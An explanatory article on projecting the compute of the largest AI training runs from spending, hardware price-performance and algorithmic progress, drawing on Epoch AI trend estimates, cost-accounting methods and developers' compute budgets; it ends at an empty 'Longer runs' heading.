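# Projecting frontier training-run compute from spending, hardware efficiency and algorithmic progress

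## How is the size of the largest training run projected?

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and a training run is the computation that produces them. During the run, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters as the model processes its training data. Researchers measure the size of a run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, where one operation is, for example, a single addition or multiplication. The largest training run is the one that has used the most FLOP to date. Because the totals now have more than 25 digits, researchers write them in shorthand, in which 4e26 is a 4 followed by 26 zeros.

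Forecasters care about training compute, the total computation used in a training run, partly because it can be measured. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early survey of the largest runs, names algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI progress. It notes that algorithms and data are hard to track, while compute is unusually easy to quantify, and that in many fields more compute led predictably to better performance. To predict when AI will reach some level of ability, many forecasters therefore first estimate the largest run developers will be able to pay for in each future year. They usually do this by multiplying projections of the money a developer will spend on one run, the computation a dollar will buy, and the efficiency that better algorithms will add.

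### From dollars to effective compute

No real training run sustains a chip's peak speed, measured in FLOP per second, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. In its survey, OpenAI used utilisation to estimate the training compute of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58e12 FLOP per second. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by 5.5 days and an assumed utilisation of 33% gives about 5e17 FLOP. OpenAI also counted the operations directly from the network's design and got 4.7e17 FLOP. The two estimates are close in this case, but OpenAI warned that the method based on chip time can easily be off by a factor of two.

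Price-performance is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. To find it, multiply the chip's peak speed by its utilisation and by the number of seconds it works before its owner replaces it, then divide by its price. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing for AI, used 4e17 FLOP per dollar for 2023. Physical compute, the number of operations the chips really perform, follows at once:

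**physical compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar**

The formula counts only the money spent on the one run. Because a cluster of chips outlasts any single run, forecasters include only part of its purchase price, the amortised cost, in proportion to how long the run occupies the machines. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware behind the biggest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the amortised cost was much lower.

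The third term covers algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's results with half the FLOP, each FLOP now does the work of two. Effective compute puts that gain in the same units as the hardware:

**effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year**

Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. In that example, a run of 1e27 physical FLOP in 2025 counts as 1e28 effective FLOP if the base year is 2020, and 1e27 if it is 2025. Davidson uses 2020 as the base year and Epoch AI's model uses 2023, so readers have to convert their effective-compute figures to the same base year before comparing them.

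Both equations are true by definition, but a forecaster can still be wrong about the numbers that go into them, especially how fast each will grow.

### Growth factors multiply

If spending doubles in a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP, physical compute triples. Because the growth factors multiply, their logarithms add. This is why forecasters like to state growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. They can add the yearly OOMs from spending, hardware and algorithms to get the total.

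The same rule holds if one divides physical compute instead into the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted trends across past models and found median growth of 1.41× a year for chip speed, 1.69× for the number of chips and 1.53× for training time. These multiply to about 3.6× a year, but training compute grew by 4.17× a year in the same analysis. The two figures differ because Epoch AI does not know all three quantities for every model. For the models where it does, their product grew by 4.27× a year. Multiplying separately measured trends can therefore give a noticeably wrong growth rate for the total, even when the quantities themselves multiply exactly to that total.

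Authors state growth as a yearly factor g, as orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or as a doubling time. OOMs a year equal log₁₀(g). The doubling time in years equals log₁₀(2), about 0.301, divided by OOMs a year, and g equals 2^(1/doubling time).

| Yearly factor | OOMs a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26× | 0.10 | 3 years |
| 1.32× | 0.12 | 2.5 years |
| 1.41× | 0.15 | 2 years |
| 2× | 0.30 | 1 year |
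| 4× | 0.60 | 6 months |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

Percentages need some care. Growth of 150% a year is a factor of 2.5, because the original amount is still there.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4e26 FLOP. Suppose also that spending grows 2× a year, price-performance 1.5× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. These growth rates are round numbers chosen only for illustration.

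| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the run | $1 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 | 6e17 | 9e17 |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 4e26 | 1.2e27 | 3.6e27 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (year 0 = 1) | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Effective compute (year 0 FLOP) | 4e26 | 3.6e27 | 3.2e28 |

Effective compute grows 9× a year, or 0.95 orders of magnitude, which compounds to 81× over the two years. Physical compute grows only 9× over the same period. Small errors in a yearly rate also compound. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2× a year instead of 3×, effective compute after two years would be 1.4e28 FLOP, less than half as much.

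### From a trend line to models with feedback

OpenAI's 2018 survey reported a trend but did not model what drove it. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI called that roughly a factor of ten a year (the doubling time works out to 11.5). It attributed part of the growth to custom chips, but most of it to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

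OpenAI conceded that cost would eventually constrain the trend, but thought the limit was remote because the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. Two months later, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) examined that limit. According to the summary in *Transformative AI and Compute*, it separated growth in FLOP per dollar from growth in spending, took a project costing 1% of US output as the limit, and estimated that the trend would run out between 3.5 and 10 years from 2018. Almost every later forecast has also separated spending from FLOP per dollar. In 2022, Epoch AI judged OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time too short and saw evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

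Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, turned the pieces into a full projection in a 2020 draft report known as "biological anchors", after its use of the human brain as a yardstick. She forecast when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. Her supply side has three parts:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and the gains level off after six OOMs.
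- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a cap.
- After a rapid scale-up to 2025, spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches a fixed share of the biggest economy's output.

Each part follows a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then flattens. Early on, price contributes 0.4 doublings a year, spending 0.5, and algorithms between 0.33 and 0.5. Together they contribute 1.2 to 1.4 doublings, so effective compute grows about 2.4× to 2.6× a year before the curves begin to flatten. All three curves depend only on the date, so the projection would not change if AI became very profitable in 2030 or began to design better chips, unless a user changed the settings by hand.

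Cotra then compares this supply with a separate estimate of the compute that a transformative model requires. She told Filan, who interviewed her about the report, that she uses the year when that compute becomes affordable as a proxy for the year when transformative AI arrives. The supply projection does not depend on the requirement estimate, which rests on its own evidence and is much more uncertain, spanning about 22 OOMs in her report.

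Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the training compute required but changed how the available compute is projected. His compute-centric model still multiplies spending, hardware efficiency and algorithmic progress, but only some of their growth is set outside the model. Investment in software and hardware research yields progress at a diminishing rate, as in economists' models of how ideas get harder to find. In the model, AI systems then take over a growing share of research tasks and of work in the wider economy, which speeds up research and raises output. Higher output pays for larger runs, which produce more capable systems.

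Davidson's intermediate results show how much this loop matters. He estimated how long effective compute would take to grow by four OOMs, his best guess for the gap between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In a toy version without automation, this takes about 8 years, with growth starting at about 0.7 OOMs a year and dropping to about 0.4 once the largest run can no longer use a rising share of the world's AI chips. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens the time to about 12 years, and adding AI automation shortens it to about 5. Automation has the largest effect in this sequence, but its estimated effect rests on growth theory and judgement, with no past trend in automated research to check it against. Davidson's median date for AI able to perform all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with Cotra's 2053. Automation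 accounts for part of that gap, along with a higher limit on spending and an allowance for using huge amounts of compute to run the finished systems.

Epoch AI returned to the simpler style in 2023 with its Direct Approach model. In each of many simulated futures, the model draws growth rates for spending and algorithmic efficiency from probability distributions and keeps them fixed, except that growth slows as each quantity nears a ceiling. The inputs don't affect one another, with one exception in the hardware part. When new chips improve slowly, owners keep their chips longer (about three years if chip speed grows 30% a year, and 12 years if it stops growing), which raises the FLOP a dollar buys. Epoch AI called the model "fundamentally extrapolative" and noted that models of this kind can overstate the chance of especially long waits, because they leave out processes that might speed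 up progress. Its advantage is that readers can check most of the growth rates against data. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), is closer to Davidson's. Research spending improves hardware and algorithms inside the model, and expanding computing capacity quickly costs extra, which prevents sudden jumps in investment.

These forecasts start from a budget, but *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) starts from chip production. It supplies the compute figures for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean uses production capacity to project the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), and projects that it will grow 2.25× a year. The leading company's share of that stock grows about 1.5× a year, so its compute grows about 3.4× a year. For the scenario's "Agent-1", trained from July 2025 to February 2026, the company holds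 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents and uses 40% of its share for training, or 648,000 H100-equivalents. At 1e15 FLOP per second each and 30% utilisation, these perform about 4e27 FLOP in eight months, which matches Dean's published figure.

Dean calculates spending last, dividing the growth in compute by the growth in FLOP per dollar, and gets a rise of about 2.4× a year. The first two steps, chip production and each company's share of the chips, are largely independent of the story in *AI 2027*. The share used for training does depend on the story, falling from 40% to 20% by the end of 2027 as the fictional company moves chips to research experiments. Dean calls that part a best guess.

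The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released its AI Futures Model at the end of 2025 and plans to revise its forecasts quarterly. In this model, the leading developer's compute over time is set in advance, and AI systems do not speed up chip design or manufacture. But software efficiency is calculated within the model. It depends on human researchers, on AI systems that take over first coding and then the choice of experiments, and on the compute available for experiments, and each further gain is harder to find.

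Compute for experiments ties together two factors that the older forecasts projected separately. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) isolates the link in one equation:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute devoted to research on algorithms, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up progress. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. A slowdown in computing budgets that affects experiments as well as training therefore lowers effective compute in two ways, through smaller runs and, after a lag, through slower algorithmic progress. A projection with fixed trends would show only the first effect. The size of the second depends on the paper's assumption that experiments are the only input to research. The paper's justification is that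 compute may be a tighter bottleneck than research labour, and that the assumption keeps the mathematics simple. If human or automated researchers can make up for missing experiments, the slowdown would have less effect on algorithmic progress.

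## How fast have training runs and their cost grown?

Every projection described so far starts from a measured trend, including those in which feedback later changes it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at about 5× a year since 2020. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen about 10,000-fold over the period. The 90% interval for annual growth is 4× to 6×. Over five years, growth at 4× would multiply compute by about 1,000, and growth at 6× by about 7,800.

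### Which models count

Epoch AI counts a language model as "frontier" if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. A model stays in the sample after larger ones overtake it, so the sample includes the leading group at each date. To estimate the trend, researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against publication date. The slope is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so a slope of 0.7 means that compute grows about fivefold each year. To get a confidence interval, they refit the line to random samples drawn from the same list of models and measure how much the slope varies.

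Forecasters want to know about the single largest run, but record holders alone make a very small dataset. For models developed outside China since late 2021, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.8× a year among the running top ten and 4.2× a year among the record holders. It considers the trend insensitive to which group is used. That is fair for describing the past, but projections over five years at the two rates differ by almost a factor of two.

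The starting date affects the estimate more. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis looked at models from all fields of AI that were in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Fitting one straight line from 2010 to May 2024 gives growth of 5.3× a year. A line with a bend around 2018 fits much better, and growth after the bend is 4.2× a year. The bend could plausibly fall anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019, and the later slope depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. These two game-playing systems used most of their enormous compute to simulate games for training data, and Epoch AI left them out as poor examples of modern AI. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3× a year.

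Epoch AI's explanation, in which it is not confident, is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using a few more chips. Runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. That would also explain why the tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI reported in 2018 did not last.

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year from June 2017, when Google researchers published the network design behind today's systems, to May 2024. (Notable models are highly cited, state of the art on a recognised test, historically important or widely used.) Much of that growth was catching up, since language models started out far smaller than the largest systems in other fields. The top ten language models reached the overall frontier around mid-2020, about when OpenAI released GPT-3,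 and their growth then slowed to 5.0× a year. A fit that allowed a sudden jump in 2020 matched the data about equally well but gave 6.7× a year, so the estimated growth rate after the catch-up depends on which curve the researchers fit.

| Models in the sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Top ten, all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
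| Top ten, all fields, without the AlphaGo systems | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Top five language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5× | 4–6× |

Epoch AI also tested the rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used about 3e23 FLOP in 2020. By March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, the largest run would have reached 1e25 FLOP at 4× a year and 3e25 at 5×, compared with an estimate of 2e25 for GPT-4. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the two rates give 4e25 and 8e25, compared with an estimate of 5e25. Matching these estimates is easier because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the models used to set the rates. Data available in mid-2020 gave growth rates of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier ones. Projecting at those rates gives between about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP for the largest run in March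 2023, which is off by roughly a factor of three in either direction.

### Estimating a run that nobody has disclosed

Few leading developers now publish how much compute a model took, so most recent points on the trend line are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, describes two main methods. Researchers prefer to count the operations when they know the model's size and the amount of training data:

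**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed**

A token is a word or a piece of one. As each token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, researchers count only the active ones.

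*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gives enough detail to apply the formula. Its model had 213 million parameters and processed 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 9.6e18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0e18. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in look-up tables, which need almost no arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8e18.

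When the parameters or tokens are secret, researchers fall back on chip-time, as OpenAI did in one of its two estimates for AlexNet. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version of ImageGPT, its 2020 image model, took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100, an Nvidia chip. It did not give the utilisation or the number format (chips run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits). Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, at which a V100 peaks at 1.25e14 FLOP per second, and 30% utilisation:

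**2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25e14 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1e21 FLOP**

Large runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilisation. Assuming 50% instead of 30% would raise the estimate by two-thirds, to 1.35e22 FLOP, so a wrong utilisation figure alone causes a limited error. A wrong guess about the number format or the chip's special circuits for AI arithmetic can cause a larger one. For MedBERT, a medical language model, that uncertainty could change the result by a factor of four.

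The serious errors arise when even the chip-time is a guess. Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of 3 either way for entries graded "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4 is graded "Speculative" because its compute estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Taken literally, that grade gives a 90% interval of about 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP. The true uncertainty may be smaller, since each model gets a single grade for compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain.

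If the hardware is also unknown, researchers can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. They fit curves of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then use the curves to find the compute that would produce the unknown model's scores. Epoch AI also used scores to find models that might exceed 1e25 FLOP, searching for those that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have passed that threshold. Because algorithms improve, a newer model can achieve the same score with less compute. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects scores, since they already assume that relationship.

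An error that affects every model equally, such as a utilisation figure that is always too low, shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The slope is wrong only if the error changes over time. That is a real risk here, because developers have become more secretive, and the worst-documented models are now the most recent ones, which have the most influence on an extrapolation.

### The largest known run

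In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. It based the estimate of hours on what was known about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up.

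Those hours allow a rough check of the published total of 5e26 FLOP. At the peak speed Epoch AI uses to convert FLOP into chip-hours, 9.89e14 FLOP per second, 246 million hours would yield 8.8e26 FLOP. The published total therefore implies utilisation of about 57%, somewhat above the usual 30% to 50%. Utilisation in that range would give 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. The published total is probably right to within about a factor of two if the hours are right, but the hours are the less certain number.

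The listing may also be out of date. The same page lists a site with about 700,000 H100-equivalents as the world's largest AI data centre, while Epoch AI's dashboard now lists one with 1.5 million. But no later estimate has replaced Grok 4's. The recent work on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, which runs to late November 2026, covers chip shipments, data centres and companies' spending on compute, but does not estimate the training compute of any closed model released in 2026.

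If Grok 4 was still the largest run in September 2026, the record had grown 25-fold since GPT-4, or about 2.5× a year over three and a half years. Growth of 5× a year from GPT-4 would have reached about 5.6e27 FLOP by then, 11 times as much. Either growth has slowed sharply or developers have trained larger models whose training compute nobody outside has estimated. A lack of money is unlikely to explain a slowdown. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. But these totals cover all of a company's computing, including serving users, so they are weak evidence about any one run. The dashboard's estimate of 5× a year doesn't rule out a slowdown, because one slow year would barely change the slope of a line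 fitted to six years of data.

A leading developer can deliberately depart from the trend, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the last, a pattern that would have put GPT-5 at around 1e27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

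In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then refines its skills and behaviour, and until 2024 it typically used about a hundredth as much compute. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for "reasoning" models that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could then cut pre-training compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches an older model with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

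OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have needed more experiments and post-training data than OpenAI could manage in time, while Anthropic's models were ahead on coding. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon make up a large part of the total, and developers could then keep improving models through post-training only by making whole runs bigger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it acknowledged that a shortage of good training data or training tasks might hold developers back. No one has yet published an estimate that tests the prediction.

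The trend is also an imperfect guide to ability, because the largest model is not always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even as the largest runs grew about 5× a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat rivals' best models. Another problem is that it is unclear which compute to count. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include some of the large model's compute, but the usual figures leave it out.

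### Two prices for the same run

Buying a cluster typically costs 10 to 100 times the amortised cost of one training run on it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. Compute projections use the amortised cost, but the purchase price is better for judging who can afford to compete, because someone has to pay for the cluster before the run starts.

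To get the purchase price, Cottier and colleagues start with the price of a chip, multiply by about 1.64 for the rest of the server, and multiply again by 1.23 for the network that connects the servers. To amortise it, they assume that chips lose value because newer ones do the same work for less. Their rate is 0.14 OOMs a year, the pace at which AI chips' performance per dollar improved, so a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. The run then pays for the value lost while it occupies the cluster:

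**amortised cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × years of use × 0.14 × ln 10**

The last two factors multiply to 0.32, so a 90-day run on a brand-new cluster costs about 8% of the purchase price. The same run on a year-old cluster costs about 6%. GPT-4's $40 million run cost is 5% of its cluster's $800 million purchase price. Runs cost much less than clusters because a run lasts months, while chips keep most of their value for years. Longer runs narrow the gap. The method assumes that the developer, or a later owner, will find good uses for the cluster afterwards.

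Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of training runs a third way, by multiplying chip-hours by the cloud rental price. This method is simpler but gives figures about twice as high on average, because rental prices include the provider's profit and large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. They applied all three methods to models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023 that ranked in the top ten by compute at release.

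| Costing | Models | Growth per year since 2016 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus energy | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| The same, without models trained on Google's own chips | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
| Purchase price of the cluster | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |

The purchase price of a training cluster and the amortised cost of a run are far apart in dollars but grow at similar rates. The purchase price should grow more slowly, because amortised cost also rises when runs get longer. With training time growing 1.2× a year, 2.4× annual growth in amortised cost would imply about 2× for the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues found 2.5×, and attribute the mismatch to the different models in each sample.

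Mixing the costings can still badly distort a forecast. Starting a projection at $800 million instead of $40 million, and treating that as spending on a single run, overstates the budget 20-fold. With costs growing 3.5× a year, the error equals about 2.4 years of growth.

The estimates are weakest for models trained on TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself (second row of the table). Google does not sell TPUs, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues chose a value between a low estimate based on manufacturing cost and a high one based on the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. For the fourth-generation TPU, the low estimate was about $2,200, the high one was about $12,100, and they used about $5,200. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate from 2.4× to 3.0× a year, a larger change than switching to any of the other costings produces.

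These figures understate the full cost of developing a model because they leave out data-centre buildings, training data and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their equity pay, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, while energy made up only 2% to 6%.

### How estimates of cost growth have changed

Earlier estimates were lower for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that costs grew by 0.49 OOMs a year, or about 3.1×. For the 25 large-scale systems the rate was only 0.2 OOMs, or 1.6×, again partly because the AlphaGo systems were so expensive for their time that later models look less extreme. Extrapolating at the faster rate from the most expensive known run of the time, at $3.27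 million, gave a $233 billion run, about 1% of US output in 2021, in 2032. The paper's best-guess projection used the slower rate and a starting point adjusted by judgement to $380 million in 2025, and reached $233 billion in 2040.

That starting point fits the $490 million estimate for Grok 4 well, but the growth rate has not held up. Using one more year of data, Cottier and colleagues estimated that costs grew 2.4× a year and extrapolated to a run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's dashboard now shows training costs rising 3.5× a year, alongside 5× annual growth in compute since 2020. Part of the difference is probably due to the later starting date and the focus on language models, whose compute has also grown faster than that of the wider top ten.

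### Does the cost trend match the compute trend?

Training costs have grown 3.5× a year and hardware price-performance about 1.4× a year. Multiplied together, these imply that compute grows 4.9× a year, close to the measured 5×. The result is 4.7× with Epoch AI's earlier price-performance figure of 1.35×, and 5.2× with the dashboard's figure of 1.49× a year since 2023. All three are within the interval of 4× to 6×. Cost growth adds about 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance about 0.15, so growing budgets account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in physical compute.

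The older cost figure, 2.4×, fits less well. Multiplied by 1.4×, it gives 3.4×, short of the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured for the top ten after 2018. Excluding the TPU models raises the cost figure to 3.0× and the product to 4.2×, which is some evidence that the uncertain TPU prices lowered the estimate. The gap could also come from the different periods covered, or from utilisation, which rose by about 1.1× a year in the 22 models for which Epoch AI had data. Developers also moved to number formats with fewer digits, which yielded one-time gains in FLOP per dollar that Cottier and colleagues did not include in their 0.14 OOMs.

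Comparing individual models gives a similar result. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, estimated compute rose 25-fold and estimated cost about 12-fold in 28 months, so FLOP per dollar about doubled, growing roughly 1.36× a year. The comparison is rough because the $490 million estimate for Grok 4, about $2 per chip-hour, may include charges that are excluded from the $40 million estimate for GPT-4.

These checks are less independent than they look, because researchers often estimate a closed model's compute as chip-hours times speed and its cost as chip-hours times price. If their chip-hour estimate is wrong by a factor of three, both figures are wrong by the same factor, and the FLOP per dollar does not reveal the error.

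## How much of a developer's compute goes into one training run?

Epoch AI estimates from indirect evidence that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $400 million, or roughly 6%, went to its largest training run that year, for GPT-4.5. Projecting a run's compute requires the cost of that run, but company accounts and news reports usually give the total.

The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. They list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years", so the 2024 figure includes only part of the money spent on research compute. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and counted $2 billion for research compute, for a total of $6.8 billion. Counting only the $1 billion would give $5.8 billion, and assuming a four-year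 schedule would give $8.8 billion. The documents also rely on projections for the last quarter. But OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and reportedly lost a lot of money, so a total in this range is plausible.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from its hardware, because it had better evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the FLOP. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of $390 million. The low ends of all three ranges give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a fifth of the year's bill. A later Epoch AI article put GPT-4.5's pre-training at around $200 million, but a footnote to the same sentence gave an expected cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.

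### Where the rest goes

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and serving users took up the remaining quarter or so of its compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of the R&D money paid for final runs, which produced the released models. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of this, with the rest going to smaller models such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo. The remaining R&D money paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

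Companies use the word "training" loosely in their accounts, so treating a reported training figure as the cost of one run greatly overestimates that cost. OpenAI's $3 billion for training is about six times the estimated cost of all its final runs that year, and outsiders don't know how the company separates training from research. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, more than eight times the estimated cost of Grok 4.

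OpenAI could have been unusual, so Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They matched each company's spending to models released about a quarter later, since developers pay for compute months before a release.

| Developer | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of all final runs |
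|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Followers can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments, so they might spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this pattern, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes money spent on them.

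These are shares of spending. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, between jobs and after failures than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training. The model attempts many tasks, and the training program adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. This stage makes the accounting harder because outsiders know little about how much compute it uses. For OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying base model.

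Reinforcement learning also uses the chips less efficiently, because the model has to generate all those attempts. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. With either range, a dollar moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning usually buys fewer FLOP, so the cost of a run can rise faster than its compute as developers do more reinforcement learning.

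### Why a budget is a poor stand-in for a run

Some models assume a developer can do a training run once it could buy enough compute for it. For OpenAI in 2024, this would allow a $6.8 billion run, 17 times the cost of GPT-4.5. With run costs growing 3.5× a year, the error equals about 2.3 years of growth. OpenAI could have put all its compute into one run only by shutting down ChatGPT and stopping its experiments. It needs users' payments to fund later runs and experiments to design them. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as in some of the models with feedback, diverting that compute would also slow the growth of effective compute.

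A forecaster can correct for this by multiplying the budget by a fixed share, but the share changes. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If the share had stayed constant, the cost of a GPT-4.5-sized run would have grown to about $700 million. But GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, while the experiments done to develop it probably used more.

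The split between R&D and serving users also changes over time, and not in the same direction at every company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half R&D and half inference, so the inference share about doubled in a year. Anthropic's serving share fell. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not disclose the split among these uses, but it says customers wanted more compute than it had, so the low serving share partly reflects a shortage of chips.

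The share is low, so developers have room to raise it. In the *AI 2027* compute forecast, the leading company trains Agent-1 on 40% of its chips for eight months, which would be about 27% of a year's compute if its stock of chips stayed constant. That is nearly five times GPT-4.5's share. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. A training run would cost $3 billion at 6% of that spending and more than $13 billion at 27%. Raising the share from 6% to 27% would be a one-time gain equal to roughly one year of growth at the 5× trend.

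### Longer runs

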